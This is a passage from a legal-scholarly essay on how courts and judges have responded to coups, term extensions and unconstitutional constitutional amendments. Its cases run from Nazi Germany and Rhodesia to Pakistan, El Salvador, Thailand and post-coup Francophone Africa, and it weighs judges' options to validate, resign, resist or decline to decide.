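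The illegalities also weakened the Centre Party in a way the totals do not show. Without its 72 votes the act would have had 372, which was enough with 109 deputies missing but sixty short if everyone had attended and the absentees had voted no. The arrests had therefore taken away the Centre's power to defeat the act by voting against it. It could still have boycotted the session with the Social Democrats, but the new attendance rule was there to defeat a boycott. The rule weakened the Centre before anyone voted, so Schneider's claim that it played no part in the result, because enough deputies attended, is true only of the count. The Centre's former leader, Heinrich Brüning, recalled that Hitler had promised a letter about restoring civil liberties in return for the party's support, but the letter never came.

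In 1957, the West German government argued before the Federal Constitutional Court that a state's school law breached a 1933 treaty with the Vatican, which Hitler's government had concluded under the Enabling Act without the Reichstag's assent. In its *Reichskonkordat* decision, the court said the act was invalid by the standards of the Weimar constitution, but that those standards could not decide the matter. It called the act "a stage in the revolutionary establishment" of the dictatorship. The court held that the treaty was valid because the new distribution of powers had taken hold in practice, at home and abroad, by September 1933. It added that a particular Nazi law could still be invalid because of its content, a question that German courts faced repeatedly after 1945.

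The doctrine of efficacy can be applied to the Nazi takeover, whose leaders had always denied making a revolution, but only in hindsight. A German judge in April 1933 had a statute that seemed to come from the constitution he served, and no obvious moment at which to ask whether that constitution had ended. Arnold Brecht, a senior Prussian official at the time, believed that judges and civil servants would probably have defended the republic against an open coup but felt bound to obey once the Reichstag had voted. Nobody can test that belief, though it fits Hitler's reasons for insisting on legality.

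### Can an amendment clause replace itself?

Suppose a constitution requires a two-thirds vote of parliament for any amendment, and two-thirds of parliament votes to replace this clause with one requiring only a simple majority. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross doubted that the old clause could authorise the new one. The new clause is supposed to get its validity from the old, but it allows amendments that the old clause forbids, and Ross thought that a rule could not derive its validity from a rule it contradicts.

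He gave the example of an absolute monarch who grants a constitution. If the constitution binds because the monarch ordered it, he can revoke it like any of his other orders. If he cannot revoke it, its authority must come from somewhere else, and the grant was a revolution. By the same reasoning, either two-thirds of parliament can revoke the simple-majority clause at any time, or the clause rests on a break with the old constitution, even though nobody broke a rule.

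Hart replied that the two clauses apply at different times, so they never conflict. Peftinas thinks this misses Ross's assumption that a rule needs a source that remains valid, but he rejects that assumption for the same reason he gives for old laws surviving a revolution. Rejecting it seems right and matches how officials behave, since many constitutions regulate changes to their own amendment rules and politicians treat those provisions as binding.

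In 1969 Ross reformulated the basic norm as a duty to obey the amending authority "until this authority itself points out a successor". This removes the contradiction, but Hitler's lawyers could have used it to argue that the Reichstag had pointed to the cabinet as its successor. So even if an amendment clause can replace itself, we still need to know whether any part of a constitution is beyond the amending power.

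Under some constitutions and court rulings, certain amendments are unconstitutional even when parliament follows the required procedure. Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist, argued in 1928 that the power to amend covered particular provisions and could not be used to destroy the identity of the constitution as a whole. Few of his colleagues accepted this. After the Second World War, Article 79 of West Germany's constitution put some principles beyond amendment, and in 1973 India's Supreme Court held that parliament could not destroy the constitution's basic structure, although no clause stated this limit.

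Anschütz objected that Schmitt's limit on amendment had no basis in the text and was only a political demand for a better constitution. This objection is strong where judges invent the limit, because a few of them can then overrule a very large elected majority. The best reply compares parliament to a trustee, whose power to manage property does not include giving it to himself. But the comparison doesn't help a judge distinguish amending a constitution from destroying it. Pakistan's judges also showed how easily a court can retreat from such a limit when they accepted that the constitution's "salient features" could evolve.

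### What a court can check

After a coup, a judge has to determine whether the country as a whole obeys the new regime. When a ruler instead uses constitutional forms, such as an amendment, he claims that the existing constitution is still in force, so the judge can test his actions against it. She can check from records whether parliament's term had expired, whether enough members voted, and whether the new wording covers the person relying on it. Striking down the amendment leaves no legal vacuum, because the old clause applies again and other laws remain in force. Unlike Munir, she does not have to explain where her own authority comes from.

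In a case about Togo, a court considered the purpose of a constitutional change as well as the procedure used to make it. On 25 March 2024, Togo's National Assembly, whose term had expired, adopted a constitution that ended direct presidential elections. It moved executive power to a new office, president of the Council. Faure Gnassingbé, Togo's president since 2005, took that office in May 2025. Togolese parties and associations sued in the Court of Justice of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS).

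On 29 January 2026 that court found an unconstitutional change of government. According to allAfrica's *Au Togo, il y a eu «un changement inconstitutionnel de gouvernement»* (2026), it held that the main aim was to get round the limits on presidential terms and leave Gnassingbé with almost the same powers. The court relied on Article 23 of the African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance, which Togo has ratified. Under that article, an amendment that infringes the principles of democratic change of government is itself an unconstitutional change of government, so the article covers cases that Kelsen's definition leaves out. The court had already condemned a new constitution in Guinea that let the president seek a third term, according to an opposition statement reproduced in Akpa's *Togo* (2026).

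The remedy was weak. République Togolaise's *Souveraineté constitutionnelle réaffirmée*, an article on a government website, correctly stresses that the judges neither annulled the new constitution nor restored the old one, and ordered only that future reforms comply with Togo's international obligations. They also rejected the claim that citizens had lost their right to take part in public affairs, since legislative elections had taken place. Togo had filed no defence, so nobody had argued its side on the purpose of the reform. The finding still stands, however, and Gnassingbé could not dismiss the judges who made it.

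Somali President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud's four-year term ended on 15 May 2026. He stayed in office, relying on amendments that lengthened terms to five years, which had passed in March in a vote the opposition boycotted. Former president Sharif Sheikh Ahmed went to court. allAfrica's *Somalia Supreme Court Rules Extension of President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud's Term Unlawful* (2026) reports that on 5 November the court rejected his challenge to the amendment process because he had no standing, but accepted his challenge to the extra year because the amendments did not expressly apply to people already in office.

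The narrow ruling was shrewd because the judges did not have to decide whether parliament may lengthen terms, or why it had done so. They left the amendments standing and limited the government to caretaker duties, with elections due within 90 days. But the day before the ruling, Mohamud had announced that he was dismissing the chief justice, which the court declared unconstitutional. ABC News' *Somalia’s top court rules president’s term extension is unlawful, deepening power struggle* (2026) relays a local report, which the network could not verify, that troops had surrounded the court and ordered the chief justice to leave. The judges did not specify what would happen if politicians missed the deadlines.

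### Capturing the court first

El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, faced no such ruling, because the Legislative Assembly, which his party controlled, had dismissed the judges of the Constitutional Chamber in May 2021 and appointed others. Later that year, according to Al Jazeera's *El Salvador approves indefinite presidential re-election*, the court ruled that running again was his human right, although the constitution clearly prohibited it. He won a second term in 2024.

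El Salvador's constitution still barred a third consecutive presidential term, and Article 248 required two successive legislatures to approve any amendment, which gave voters an election in between. ConstitutionNet's *From Term Limits to No Limits* describes how the outgoing Assembly amended Article 248 in April 2024 so that one legislature could both approve and ratify an amendment, and how the new Assembly ratified the change in January 2025. The change followed the correct procedure, but it was a practical case of Ross's puzzle, in which an amendment clause is used to replace itself. The new text kept an existing ban on altering the rules on presidential re-election.

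On 31 July 2025 the Assembly altered them anyway, voting 57 to 3 to allow indefinite re-election, lengthen the presidential term from five years to six and abolish run-off elections. International IDEA's *El Salvador* (2025) notes that deputies ratified the package without debate. El Salvador Now's *Nuevas Ideas relied on Diario Oficial certifications to ratify constitutional amendments* (2025) reports that they approved and ratified it on the same night, using certificates from the official gazette.

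Article 248 forbade this amendment, so a judge could strike it down without the doctrine of unconstitutional amendments. Under Kelsen's definition, the amendment looks like a plain revolution. But a challenger would have to make this argument to the chamber that had already set aside the ban on a second term. She could not easily avoid the chamber by asking whether a new legal order had replaced the old one, because Bukele's government says that the old constitution is still in force, as amended, and the chamber has the final word on what it means.

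The popular acceptance test would not help her much either, because Bukele won re-election before the change and a court could treat his victory as strong evidence of support. However, voters had chosen him for a five-year term, under rules that gave them an election before any amendment could take effect. His victory does not show whether they also accepted the loss of that safeguard, and nobody asked them.

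## Courts that endorse coups as a matter of routine

Officers who seize power by force have usually been able to get a favorable ruling without replacing the judges. El Salvador's ruling party, by contrast, replaced the constitutional judges before it needed a ruling from them.

### Seven out of eight

Mahmud's 1994 survey is still the closest thing to a count of such rulings. Four of its thirteen cases concerned regimes that were no longer in power (in Ghana, Pakistan in 1972, Cyprus and Grenada), and one concerned a failed coup in Bophuthatswana. In the other eight, judges ruled on a usurper who was still in office, and local judges upheld the usurper's rule in seven.

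Nigeria in 1970 was a partial exception. The judges struck down the confiscation decree but still treated the soldiers as a lawful interim government that the surviving ministers had invited in. The soldiers annulled that judgment by decree, and two years later the same court accepted the annulment. In 1986, after another coup, Nigeria's Court of Appeal refused to follow the 1970 ruling, explaining that it was concerned with the law "as it is, not as it ought to be". This may be why George Williams could write, in *The case that stopped a coup*, that no domestic court had denied legitimacy to a usurper in control before Fiji's Prasad litigation.

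Most coups never produce a judgment, so seven out of eight is not the rate at which courts ratify them. *A ruler's shield* (Odinkalu, 2025) cites a count of 106 successful coups in Africa between 1950 and early 2022, while Mahmud found judgments from eight African territories. Coups that never reached a judgment are unlikely to resemble those that did, because people who expect to lose don't sue, and a junta that expects to lose can close the court, as Niger's did with its constitutional court after the 2023 coup.

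Mahmud also left out countries with civil-law systems, where codes matter more than precedent, arguing that usurpers there did not think courts could question their validity. No later study seems to have made a wider count. Peftinas adds later cases, including Fiji's, but analyses their reasoning and does not estimate a rate. It is still possible to check whether judges outside the common-law world have behaved differently when they did rule.

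### Argentina and Thailand: control as a title

On 6 September 1930, General José Félix Uriburu overthrew Argentina's elected president, Hipólito Yrigoyen. Four days later the Supreme Court recognised the new government in an *acordada*, a formal resolution that judges issue outside any lawsuit, so nobody argued the other side. The judges called the new regime a de facto government whose title no one could successfully challenge in court, because it held the force needed to keep order. They added that it had promised to uphold the constitution, and that the courts would restore individual rights if its officials violated them.

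The judges had adapted an older rule about officials with defective appointments. If a clerk registers a marriage and his appointment later turns out to be void, the marriage stands because the couple relied on him in good faith. The rule is meant to protect the public when the wrong person holds a lawful office. By extending it to a whole government, the judges also protected the usurper.

The court recognised another military government in 1943. In 1947 a Congress loyal to Juan Perón, who had risen to power through that government, removed most of the judges on charges that included these recognitions. Their successors went further, holding that decrees with the force of law stayed in force after elected government returned, even if Congress never ratified them. In 1984, after the last dictatorship, a newly appointed court reversed this and held that such decrees stayed in force only if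 the elected authorities accepted them, expressly or tacitly. In 1990, after President Carlos Menem had enlarged the court, it returned to the earlier view. A constitutional amendment rejected the doctrine in 1994.

Thailand, which has had about a dozen successful coups since 1932, kept its doctrine much more stable. In 1953 the Supreme Court held that the group behind the 1947 coup had successfully taken power and could therefore make, change and repeal laws, since the country could not otherwise remain at peace. In 1962 it treated the orders of a later coup leader as law, although no legislature had approved them.

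Thai law punishes overthrowing the constitution with death or life imprisonment, so successful juntas have routinely granted themselves amnesties, by statute or in an interim constitution. An amnesty is valid only if the junta has the power to make law, and under the court's doctrine, a successful coup gives it that power.

Activists from a group called Resistant Citizen tested this after General Prayut Chan-o-cha's coup of May 2014. Thai law allows private prosecutions, and in 2015 they accused Prayut and other junta leaders of insurrection. The lower courts dismissed the case, and in June 2018 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal. It reasoned that the junta had held sovereign power in fact and that the interim constitution, which the junta itself had issued, had excused its members. One Supreme Court judge, Kirati Kanjanarin, had argued in a separate opinion in 2009 that courts should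 stop accepting a seizure of power as a source of sovereignty because doing so encouraged further coups, but his colleagues did not adopt his view.

### Zimbabwe: a coup that nobody opposed in court

Zimbabwe's army confined President Robert Mugabe to his house in mid-November 2017. He resigned on 21 November, and Emmerson Mnangagwa, the vice-president Mugabe had recently dismissed, took the oath of office on 24 November. That same day the High Court declared the army's intervention lawful.

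Two citizens, Joseph Sibanda and Leonard Chikomba, had brought the case against Mugabe and the defence authorities, among others. George Chiweshe, the head of the High Court and a former army officer, made the order by consent, meaning that the other parties agreed to it. The order relied on section 212 of the constitution, which requires the defence forces to uphold the constitution. It stated that the soldiers had stopped unelected people around Mugabe from exercising powers that belonged to elected officials.

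Critics raised strong objections. They pointed to the next section of the constitution, under which only the president can authorise the deployment of the forces. They also argued that a consent order gives a court no opposing argument to weigh, and that parties cannot make an unlawful act lawful by agreeing that it is lawful. *Popular Coups d'état in Africa*, published by the South African conflict-resolution organisation ACCORD, lists the episode among takeovers that had wide civilian support but that no constitution provided for.

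The order treated the constitution as unbroken, so the judge never had to ask whether the new rulers were effective or accepted. Mnangagwa's claim to office rested on Mugabe's resignation, and the order protected that claim by removing the objection that soldiers had forced Mugabe to resign.

### Burkina Faso and Mali: filling a vacancy

In most French-speaking African states a separate constitutional court decides whether the presidency is vacant. In 2022 Burkina Faso's Constitutional Council used this ordinary function to install two coup leaders in one year. Dabiré and Socher, in *Para-constitutional review under military rule in Francophone Africa*, set out the steps it took after Lieutenant-Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba's coup in January:

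- It declared the presidency vacant, without regard to the coup that had emptied it.
- In a second decision on the same day, it designated Damiba as president, because the junta's own Transitional Charter said so.
- It received his oath.

Captain Ibrahim Traoré overthrew Damiba that September, and the Council repeated the procedure for him. In between, it had described the Charter as having "constitutional value complementing the Constitution". This understated the Charter's status, since by its own terms the Charter prevails over the constitution if the two conflict.

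Mali's Constitutional Court acted faster. In May 2021 soldiers under Colonel Assimi Goïta arrested the interim president, who resigned. Within days the court ruled that Goïta should fill the vacancy. Both countries' constitutions outlaw coups, and neither court considered those provisions.

Dabiré and Socher call the result "para-constitutionality", meaning a set of rules that judges apply in place of the constitution's own. Mali's judges nevertheless returned to the constitution's text when people tried to use it against Goïta. After the official transition period ended in March 2024, the court refused to decide a request to declare an institutional vacuum. In 2025 a petitioner asked it to remove Goïta. The court answered that only three-quarters of the members of parliament could start that procedure, and that there was no elected parliament. Goïta's junta had replaced parliament with its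 own council, so nobody could start impeaching him.

The Malian court did resist once, in April 2024, when an anti-corruption organisation persuaded it to strike down a law on the pay of the junta's legislators. Soldiers detained and questioned the organisation's president, the regime amended the law, and in June the court approved the new version.

Dabiré and Socher reject these decisions on strictly legal grounds but concede that the courts may have been trying to preserve some legal order and their own existence. This explanation is harder to accept because the surviving courts have not done more to protect that order. Mali's court declared that it had no power to review a suspension of political parties, and Burkina Faso's has not ruled on the dissolution of all parties, although the country's constitution protects the multi-party system from amendment.

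### Madagascar: the court that the colonel had suspended

In autumn 2025, young people in Madagascar protested against water and power cuts, and the security forces killed more than twenty people. An army unit, CAPSAT, then joined the protesters, and President Andry Rajoelina fled on 12 October. Two days later the National Assembly impeached him, and CAPSAT's commander, Colonel Michaël Randrianirina, announced that he had taken power. According to International IDEA's *Military takes power as President Rajoelina is impeached* (2025), Randrianirina said he was suspending the constitution and the High Constitutional Court. The court handed him the presidency the same day.

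Ramasy (2025), in *Rebuilding and constitutional transition in Madagascar*, goes through its reasoning. The request came from a vice-president of the Assembly, Siteny Randrianasoloniaiko, whom the constitution did not entitle to make one. The judges set this aside by relying on a power to regulate state institutions, which rested only on their own 2018 ruling. They then worked down the line of succession:

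- Rajoelina had passively abandoned his office by leaving the country.
- The president of the Senate should have replaced him, but the Senate's standing committee had removed that man two days earlier. Its rules required a vote of two-thirds of the senators.
- The government should then have acted collectively, but the judges found it unable to keep the country running.
- The military authority, represented by the colonel, was therefore best placed to act as head of state.

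Each step resembles ordinary constitutional reasoning, but the last has no basis in the constitution. A government can hardly function once the army has stopped obeying it, so the colonel's mutiny helped produce the incapacity that the court used to justify choosing him. Ramasy lists earlier endorsements by Madagascan judges in 1972, 1975, 2002 and 2009, the last of which benefited Rajoelina himself.

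The court had better evidence of public support than most courts ruling on coups. Crowds celebrated, and in a late-2024 survey that Ramasy cites, 60 per cent of Madagascans thought the army could legitimately take over when elected leaders abused their power. However, the court based its ruling on vacancy and the need for the state to continue, not on public acceptance.

The ruling gave the colonel a title he has used ever since. His decrees cite the ruling directly after the constitution, as does Gouvernement de Madagascar's *Décret n° 2026-973 portant nomination du Directeur du Cabinet Militaire* (2026), which concerned a post on the prime minister's staff.

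The judges had also called for elections within sixty days, but three weeks later they allowed a postponement under their supervision if objective conditions required one. The presidential election still had no date in November 2026, when the court, answering a question from the colonel, said he could hold a referendum on a new constitution first. The 2025 ruling had forbidden revising the constitution during the interim. Diapason's *Référendum constitutionnel avant la présidentielle* (2026), an opinion article, explains the court's reasoning that a revision changes the existing constitution, whereas voters who adopt a new one exercise the people's original power to found a legal order, which the earlier ruling had not forbidden.

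The distinction is respectable in theory but odd in effect, because an interim ruler who may not amend a single article may propose replacing the whole constitution. The court did impose conditions. According to Mandimbisoa R.'s *La HCC ouvre la voie à un référendum constitutionnel avant la présidentielle* (2026), three-quarters of the Assembly must approve the draft before the public votes. The Assembly predates the coup, so this is a real check if its members are free to refuse. But the court did not specify who should write the draft. A green party protested that the opinion contradicted the court's earlier decisions and that the authorities should keep to their interim mandate, according to allAfrica's *Parti Vert Hasin'i Madagasikara* (2026).

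Meanwhile the court was now enforcing its rules on who may petition it. In May 2026 it dismissed a lawmaker's attempt to remove the colonel because the request did not meet the constitutional requirements (Africanews, *Madagascar's top court dismisses lawmaker's bid to oust military ruler*, 2026). On 2 December it dismissed a petition from Randrianasoloniaiko, whom deputies had just voted out of the Assembly's leadership, for lack of standing. Midi Madagasikara's *Siteny Randrianasoloniaiko* (2026) called this a reversal, since his earlier petition had brought the colonel to office. As in Mali, the judges interpreted the constitution more loosely when installing a military ruler than when hearing later challenges.

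### Why judges agree

Fear is the obvious explanation, and judges have reason to be afraid. In December 2025 Madagascar's new rulers announced that three constitutional judges had resigned and swore in successors. International IDEA's *Junta replaces three Constitutional Court judges following disputed resignations* (2025) records that the three denied resigning and said armed soldiers had escorted them from their homes to the ceremony. Their court had already endorsed the colonel's takeover, so compliance had not protected them.

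Judges may fear for their court as well as for themselves. Asiedu, in *Guinea, Gabon, and the judicial certification of post-coup rule in Africa*, argues that certifying a coup leader's election lets judges keep their court relevant and present their compliance as a legal duty. In January 2026, Guinea's Supreme Court confirmed that General Mamady Doumbouya had won election with more than 86 per cent of the vote. It checked the procedure but not whether the contest had been open.

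The rare refusals fit this explanation fairly well. The Fijian appeal judges of 2001 came from other countries in the region, and the government had promised to respect their decision. The Privy Council judges who ruled against Smith were in London. Foreign judges are not always bolder, though. Uganda's chief justice in 1966, Udo Udoma, was a Nigerian and one of the expatriates whose careers *The Portable Coup* follows. His court upheld Obote, but he worked in Kampala for the government he was judging.

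Shared interest explains some rulings better than fear does. All of Rhodesia's senior judges belonged to the white minority whose rule Smith was defending, and Munir had seen a draft of the decree before he upheld it. Rulers can also create a shared interest by appointing judges. General Brice Oligui Nguema had installed all nine members of Gabon's Constitutional Court before it confirmed his election in 2025. Kureshi (2021) uses the case of Pakistan to argue that judges' preferences develop through their relationship with a regime. Pakistan's judges were Ayub's junior partners but became Musharraf's main challengers.

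Shared interest does not explain the 2025 ruling in Madagascar, because Rajoelina had appointed at least three of the judges on the court that replaced him. Mahmud warns that there is too little public information about judges' backgrounds and loyalties for any systematic test.

Some judges may approve a coup in the hope of getting elections in return. Musharraf met the deadline Pakistan's judges set him, but the colonel missed his. The weakness of this arrangement is that the court gives its approval before the soldier holds elections. The courts in Burkina Faso and Mali asked for very little in return, and Zimbabwe's consent order set the army no deadline.

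Under the doctrine of efficacy, a judge who finds that the new rulers are in control has nothing more to decide. This describes Thailand, where a judge who wanted to rule against a coup would have had to overturn more than sixty years of precedent. Elsewhere, the doctrines vary far more than the results. Zimbabwe's court relied on the army's constitutional duties, Burkina Faso's on a vacancy in the presidency, and Madagascar's on the continuity of the state, but all three ruled in favor of those who held military power. A test of control also can't explain the 1972 ruling in Pakistan that Yahya Khan's decrees had never been law.

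Fear for the court's survival, along with sympathy for the new rulers in some places, explains more of the rulings that endorse coups than doctrine does. Doctrine matters most when judges are otherwise free to refuse, as Fiji's were in 2001.

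## The judge's choice: serve, resign or resist

Even a judge who dares not rule against a new regime can leave the bench or avoid the question. Mahmud lists four options for a court or judge facing a successful coup:

- Validate the coup, on whatever theory.
- Hold strictly to the old constitution and treat anything that conflicts with it as void.
- Resign.
- Declare that the coup's validity is a political question outside the court's power, and get on with other cases.

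Judges who resist stay in office without approving the coup, so an argument for staying in office is not in itself an argument for validating it.

### "If I go, someone worse takes my place"

Mahmud, drawing on Claire Palley's study of the Rhodesian judges, reports that fear of packed courts largely decided them, Chief Justice Beadle in particular, to stay after 1965. Their argument needs four premises:

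- If I resign, the regime will fill my seat.
- My successor will decide cases worse than I would.
- The regime will let me decide them better, even when it cares about the result.
- The good I do this way outweighs the standing that my presence gives the regime.

There is strong evidence that a regime can replace judges who leave. Fiji's government dismissed every judge in 2009 and re-established the courts within days. But replacing one judge is easier than replacing a whole bench. Rhodesia had nine High Court judges. If each assumed that resigning would not affect what the others did, all nine would stay and the regime would never have to find replacements. John Eekelaar thought the Rhodesian judges underestimated the political damage their resignations could have done.

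The second premise depends on whether the judge's vote matters. In August 1968 the nine judges met privately for a day to discuss the regime's legality. Five had already said that the pre-independence constitution was no longer valid, according to the Press's *Judges Confer In Rhodesia* (1968), so replacing one of the other four could not have changed the majority view. The premise is more plausible for a judge who tries cases alone, since her successor might convict people she would have acquitted.

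The evidence on the third premise is mixed. In 1973, as WordDisk's *Bennie Goldin* recounts, Beadle and two colleagues reversed the conviction of Peter Niesewand, a journalist accused of revealing official secrets. That case did not concern the regime's right to govern. In March 1968, when that right was in question, Beadle's court refused to stop the hanging of men whom the Queen had reprieved.

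A judge's standards can also change. On the day Smith declared independence, Beadle moved into Government House to support the Governor. He refused to swear in the regime's replacement for the Governor because doing so would be a crime. The regime threatened his job but then left him alone, and he noted in his diary that it was not ready for a showdown with the judges. Less than three years later, he held that its constitution was the law. He may have changed less than this suggests, because he had told his colleagues beforehand that he would not lead a judicial rebellion. But the judges were probably strongest in those first months, before they had ruled on anything.

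Nobody can measure the fourth premise. A censor or a prison governor could make the same argument. That doesn't make it false, but a judge who relies on it should be able to name rulings she would refuse to give, because otherwise her staying in office does not constrain the regime.

In *Hard Cases in Wicked Legal Systems* (1991), the legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus studied how South African judges applied apartheid statutes. Some treated a statute as a plain fact and gave effect to whatever parliament had evidently intended. Others read it in the light of common-law principles such as fairness and equal treatment, and sometimes ruled against the government as a result. Dyzenhaus argued that the second approach was legally as well as morally better, because a government that chooses to rule through law takes on a duty to justify its orders to the people under them. South African lawyers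 had already debated whether such judges should stay in office. Raymond Wacks argued in 1984 that a judge who thought the system unjust should resign, since the law left too little room to do good, and John Dugard replied that it left enough to justify staying.

Dyzenhaus's approach supports the third premise only for judges who actually use it. Munir did the reverse in 1958, when he read President Mirza's order as removing more rights than it did. The approach also fits apartheid better than a coup. South Africa's judges had long accepted parliament's power to legislate, but a judge who reads a junta's decree generously to help a prisoner has already treated the decree as law.

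### Two Rhodesian resignations

Justice John Fieldsend resigned on 4 March 1968, two days before the hangings. In a letter to the Secretary for Justice, which Mahmud quotes, he gave the government's refusal to recognise appeals to the Privy Council as a main reason. He wrote that staying would mean accepting that the country had abandoned the 1961 constitution as a standard for judging and as the source of the court's authority.

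Justice Dendy Young, the senior judge of the General Division, which tried cases at first instance, also resigned in August, after the Privy Council had ruled the regime unlawful. He said in open court in Bulawayo that the High Court had always sat under the lawful sovereign, and that the regime had accepted this by carrying out the court's orders. The Privy Council was the High Court's highest court of appeal, so he argued that its judgment was the High Court's own, and that a country that rejected the Privy Council was also rejecting the High Court. He denied that resignations would bring disorder, since the people who had created any new system of law could appoint judges to run it.

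Beadle answered the following month that knowing others will stay and win the battle does not justify a soldier's desertion. The comparison assumes that the judges who stayed were on Young's side, but Beadle made it in the judgment that declared the regime lawful.

Mahmud has better objections to resignation. It puts a heavy burden on people who have done nothing wrong. The public already knows that a coup has happened, and encouraging defiance is not a judge's job. The regime also gets a seat to fill. But resigning denies the usurper a favourable judgment from that judge, who can also use it to tell the public that the usurper's claim to be preserving the law is false.

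Resignation can work as a public protest only if the judge gives reasons and people can read them. NZPA-Reuter's *Salisbury Awaits Execution Hour* reports that censors removed the news of Fieldsend's resignation from the Rhodesia Herald, along with another judge's criticism of the court. This left most of the top half of the front page blank, so readers could at least tell that the government was hiding something. When two young judges resigned in South Africa without explanation, a commentary kept by South African History Online offered three possible reasons, all of them good, and concluded that nobody knew why they had resigned.

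### What the oath allows

Most Rhodesian judges had sworn their oaths under the 1961 constitution. *Rhodesian Judges In A Dilemma* (The Press, 1968) reports that lawyers in Salisbury expected any judge who ignored the Privy Council to resign, and possibly to take a new appointment with an oath to the Rhodesian state. The judges who stayed kept their old appointments while enforcing a different constitution.

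A judge who has sworn to uphold a constitution can still ask whether it is in force, because she cannot keep a promise to apply it without checking that it is the one the government is relying on. Uganda's judges reasoned in much this way in 1966. The oath more plausibly bars her from finding that the overthrow was lawful, because the constitution she swore to uphold does not permit it. She could still find that the constitution is no longer in force. Her own appointment would then have lost its basis, and she would need a new one to continue, which is close to Young's conclusion.

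In 1977 Zia, Pakistan's military ruler, deleted the references to the constitution from the judges' oath, so that they promised only to act in accordance with the law. Mahmud argues that this promise still let judges review a usurper's decrees, since a country's law includes principles older than the regime. In 1981 Zia removed this basis for review by requiring an oath of fidelity to the new regime. Nineteen judges lost their posts, some because they refused and others because he did not invite them to swear. Anwarul Haq was one of those who refused. He had been chief justice when the Supreme Court validated Zia's coup in 1977, a decision that kept his court in place for about three years.

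In January 2000, while challenges to his coup were awaiting a hearing, Musharraf required judges to swear to serve under his provisional constitutional order. Chief Justice Saeeduzzaman Siddiqui and five other members of the Supreme Court refused and lost their seats. The remaining judges and their new colleagues validated the coup that May in the Zafar Ali Shah case. The new oath may not have stopped them from examining the question, as they said, but Musharraf had used it to remove the judges most likely to rule against him.

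### Nigeria's judges rule against the army

The Lakanmi case of 1970 concerned a decree that confirmed the forfeiture of named people's assets and barred the courts from reviewing the orders behind it. The military government argued that it had taken power in a revolution and could rule by decree without limit. Nigeria's Supreme Court disagreed, in these steps:

- In January 1966, after some officers had attempted a coup, the surviving ministers asked the army's commander to deal with the rebellion and then return power to them.
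- This was an agreed transfer and not a revolution, so the 1963 constitution survived, subject to necessity.
- No necessity required the government to shut out the courts, or to legislate against named individuals, which amounted to finding them guilty without a trial.

The first step was weak. The prime minister had died in the attempted coup, and the legal scholar Abiola Ojo pointed out that without him or an acting replacement, nobody could lawfully call a cabinet meeting. The judges had also chosen a poor case, and a newspaper remarked that the court had taken its stand "on a banana skin". Much of the public supported the forfeitures as a measure against corruption.

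The soldiers annulled the ruling with Decree No. 28, which declared that both 1966 coups had been revolutions that abolished the whole previous legal order. The court gave way and added that the decree merely confirmed an existing ban on review, which implied that its own ruling had been wrong. The judges' only gain was forcing the army to drop its story about an invitation from the ministers.

Mahmud takes Lakanmi as evidence that strict loyalty to the old constitution is futile, and cites a principle from a Rhodesian judgment that a judge should not make an order he knows nobody can carry out. Fieldsend argued against such reasoning in the Madzimbamuto case, writing that for a court "to be deterred by fear of failure is merely to acquiesce ...". Futility is also hard to judge in advance, as Musharraf found.

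### Pakistan, 2007

On 3 November 2007, while the Supreme Court was considering whether Musharraf could lawfully be re-elected president, he declared an emergency and demanded another oath from judges. That evening, Chief Justice Iftikhar Chaudhry and six colleagues ordered officials not to act on the emergency and judges not to take the oath. About sixty judges of the higher courts lost their posts because they refused the oath or Musharraf did not offer it to them.

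Lawyers had been boycotting courts and demonstrating since March 2007, when Musharraf first suspended Chaudhry. The Supreme Court reinstated him that July. The lawyers continued their boycott after November despite mass arrests. Even after Musharraf had gone, the elected government delayed restoring Chaudhry until a lawyers' march approached Islamabad in March 2009.

The judges who refused in 2000 made the same choice and simply lost their jobs. In 2007 far more judges refused, the ruler was already unpopular, and organised lawyers made it hard to run the courts without those judges. A judge thinking of refusing should probably pay more attention to those conditions than to the legal merits.

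Chaudhry had himself taken Musharraf's oath in 2000. If he had refused, he would not have been chief justice in 2007, so his career supports the case for staying in office better than Beadle's does. But that support came only after seven years, during which he had helped to validate the coup.

### Declining to decide

The leading precedent for treating the question as political is *Luther v. Borden*, which the United States Supreme Court decided in 1849. In the early 1840s Rhode Island still governed itself under a royal charter of 1663, and most men without land could not vote. Reformers led by Thomas Dorr held their own convention, adopted a constitution and elected Dorr governor. The charter government declared martial law, and its agents, including Luther Borden, broke into the house of Martin Luther, one of Dorr's supporters. Luther sued for trespass, arguing that Borden had no official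 authority because the people had replaced the charter government.

Chief Justice Roger Taney declined to rule on that claim for several reasons. The federal constitution guarantees each state a republican government, but he held that Congress and the president were responsible for enforcing this, and the president had already backed the charter government. He also reasoned that judges had no good way to establish the facts and that different juries might reach different results. A state court that found its own government displaced "would cease to be a court", because its authority came from that government.

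Mahmud thinks this reasoning suits coups even better, and cites the American constitutional scholar Alexander Bickel, who gave four reasons for courts to hold back. The issue may be strange and resist principled answers. It may be so momentous that it could unbalance the judges. Judges may worry less that their ruling will be ignored than that it will be obeyed when it should not be. They may also feel the weakness of an unelected institution. Mahmud thinks all four concerns arise after a coup, but worries more about usurpers ignoring an adverse ruling. Mahmud also argues that courts that did rule have swung between efficacy, necessity, public policy and mixtures of them, so one more judgment would only add to the confusion.

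Taney's own opinion supports the objection that a court has already answered the question if it goes on enforcing the regime's laws. He wrote that a court which decides at all "necessarily affirms the existence and authority of the government" it serves. The result supports this, because Borden won, and he could win only if the charter government had been entitled to send him.

Two other difficulties are specific to coups. Taney could defer to a president and a Congress whose authority neither side disputed, but after a coup the only executive left to defer to is usually the usurper. Mahmud also wants judges to stay in office to protect basic rights against the new rulers, which they cannot do without striking down some decrees. To strike down a decree, they need a law that ranks above it, and by naming that law they decide that the regime's power is limited.

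### What followed

Some of the courts Mahmud surveyed considered the option he recommends, but none took it, so nobody knows whether a usurper would tolerate a court that declined to approve him.

By staying in office, the Rhodesian judges were able to save Niesewand from his conviction, but they lost the trust of some people outside the country. Hansard (1968), the record of Britain's parliamentary debates, shows MPs objecting that October to a proposed settlement with Smith that relied on Rhodesia's judges as a safeguard, because those judges had just ignored the Privy Council. The minister, George Thomson, replied that the judges' position would be different once the country returned to legality.

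Judges who refused to serve a new regime rarely changed who governed. In 1987 Fiji's Supreme Court denounced that year's first coup as illegal and agreed to hear a petition from the deposed government. After a second coup, the judges refused to transfer their allegiance and eventually left, and the regime replaced them.

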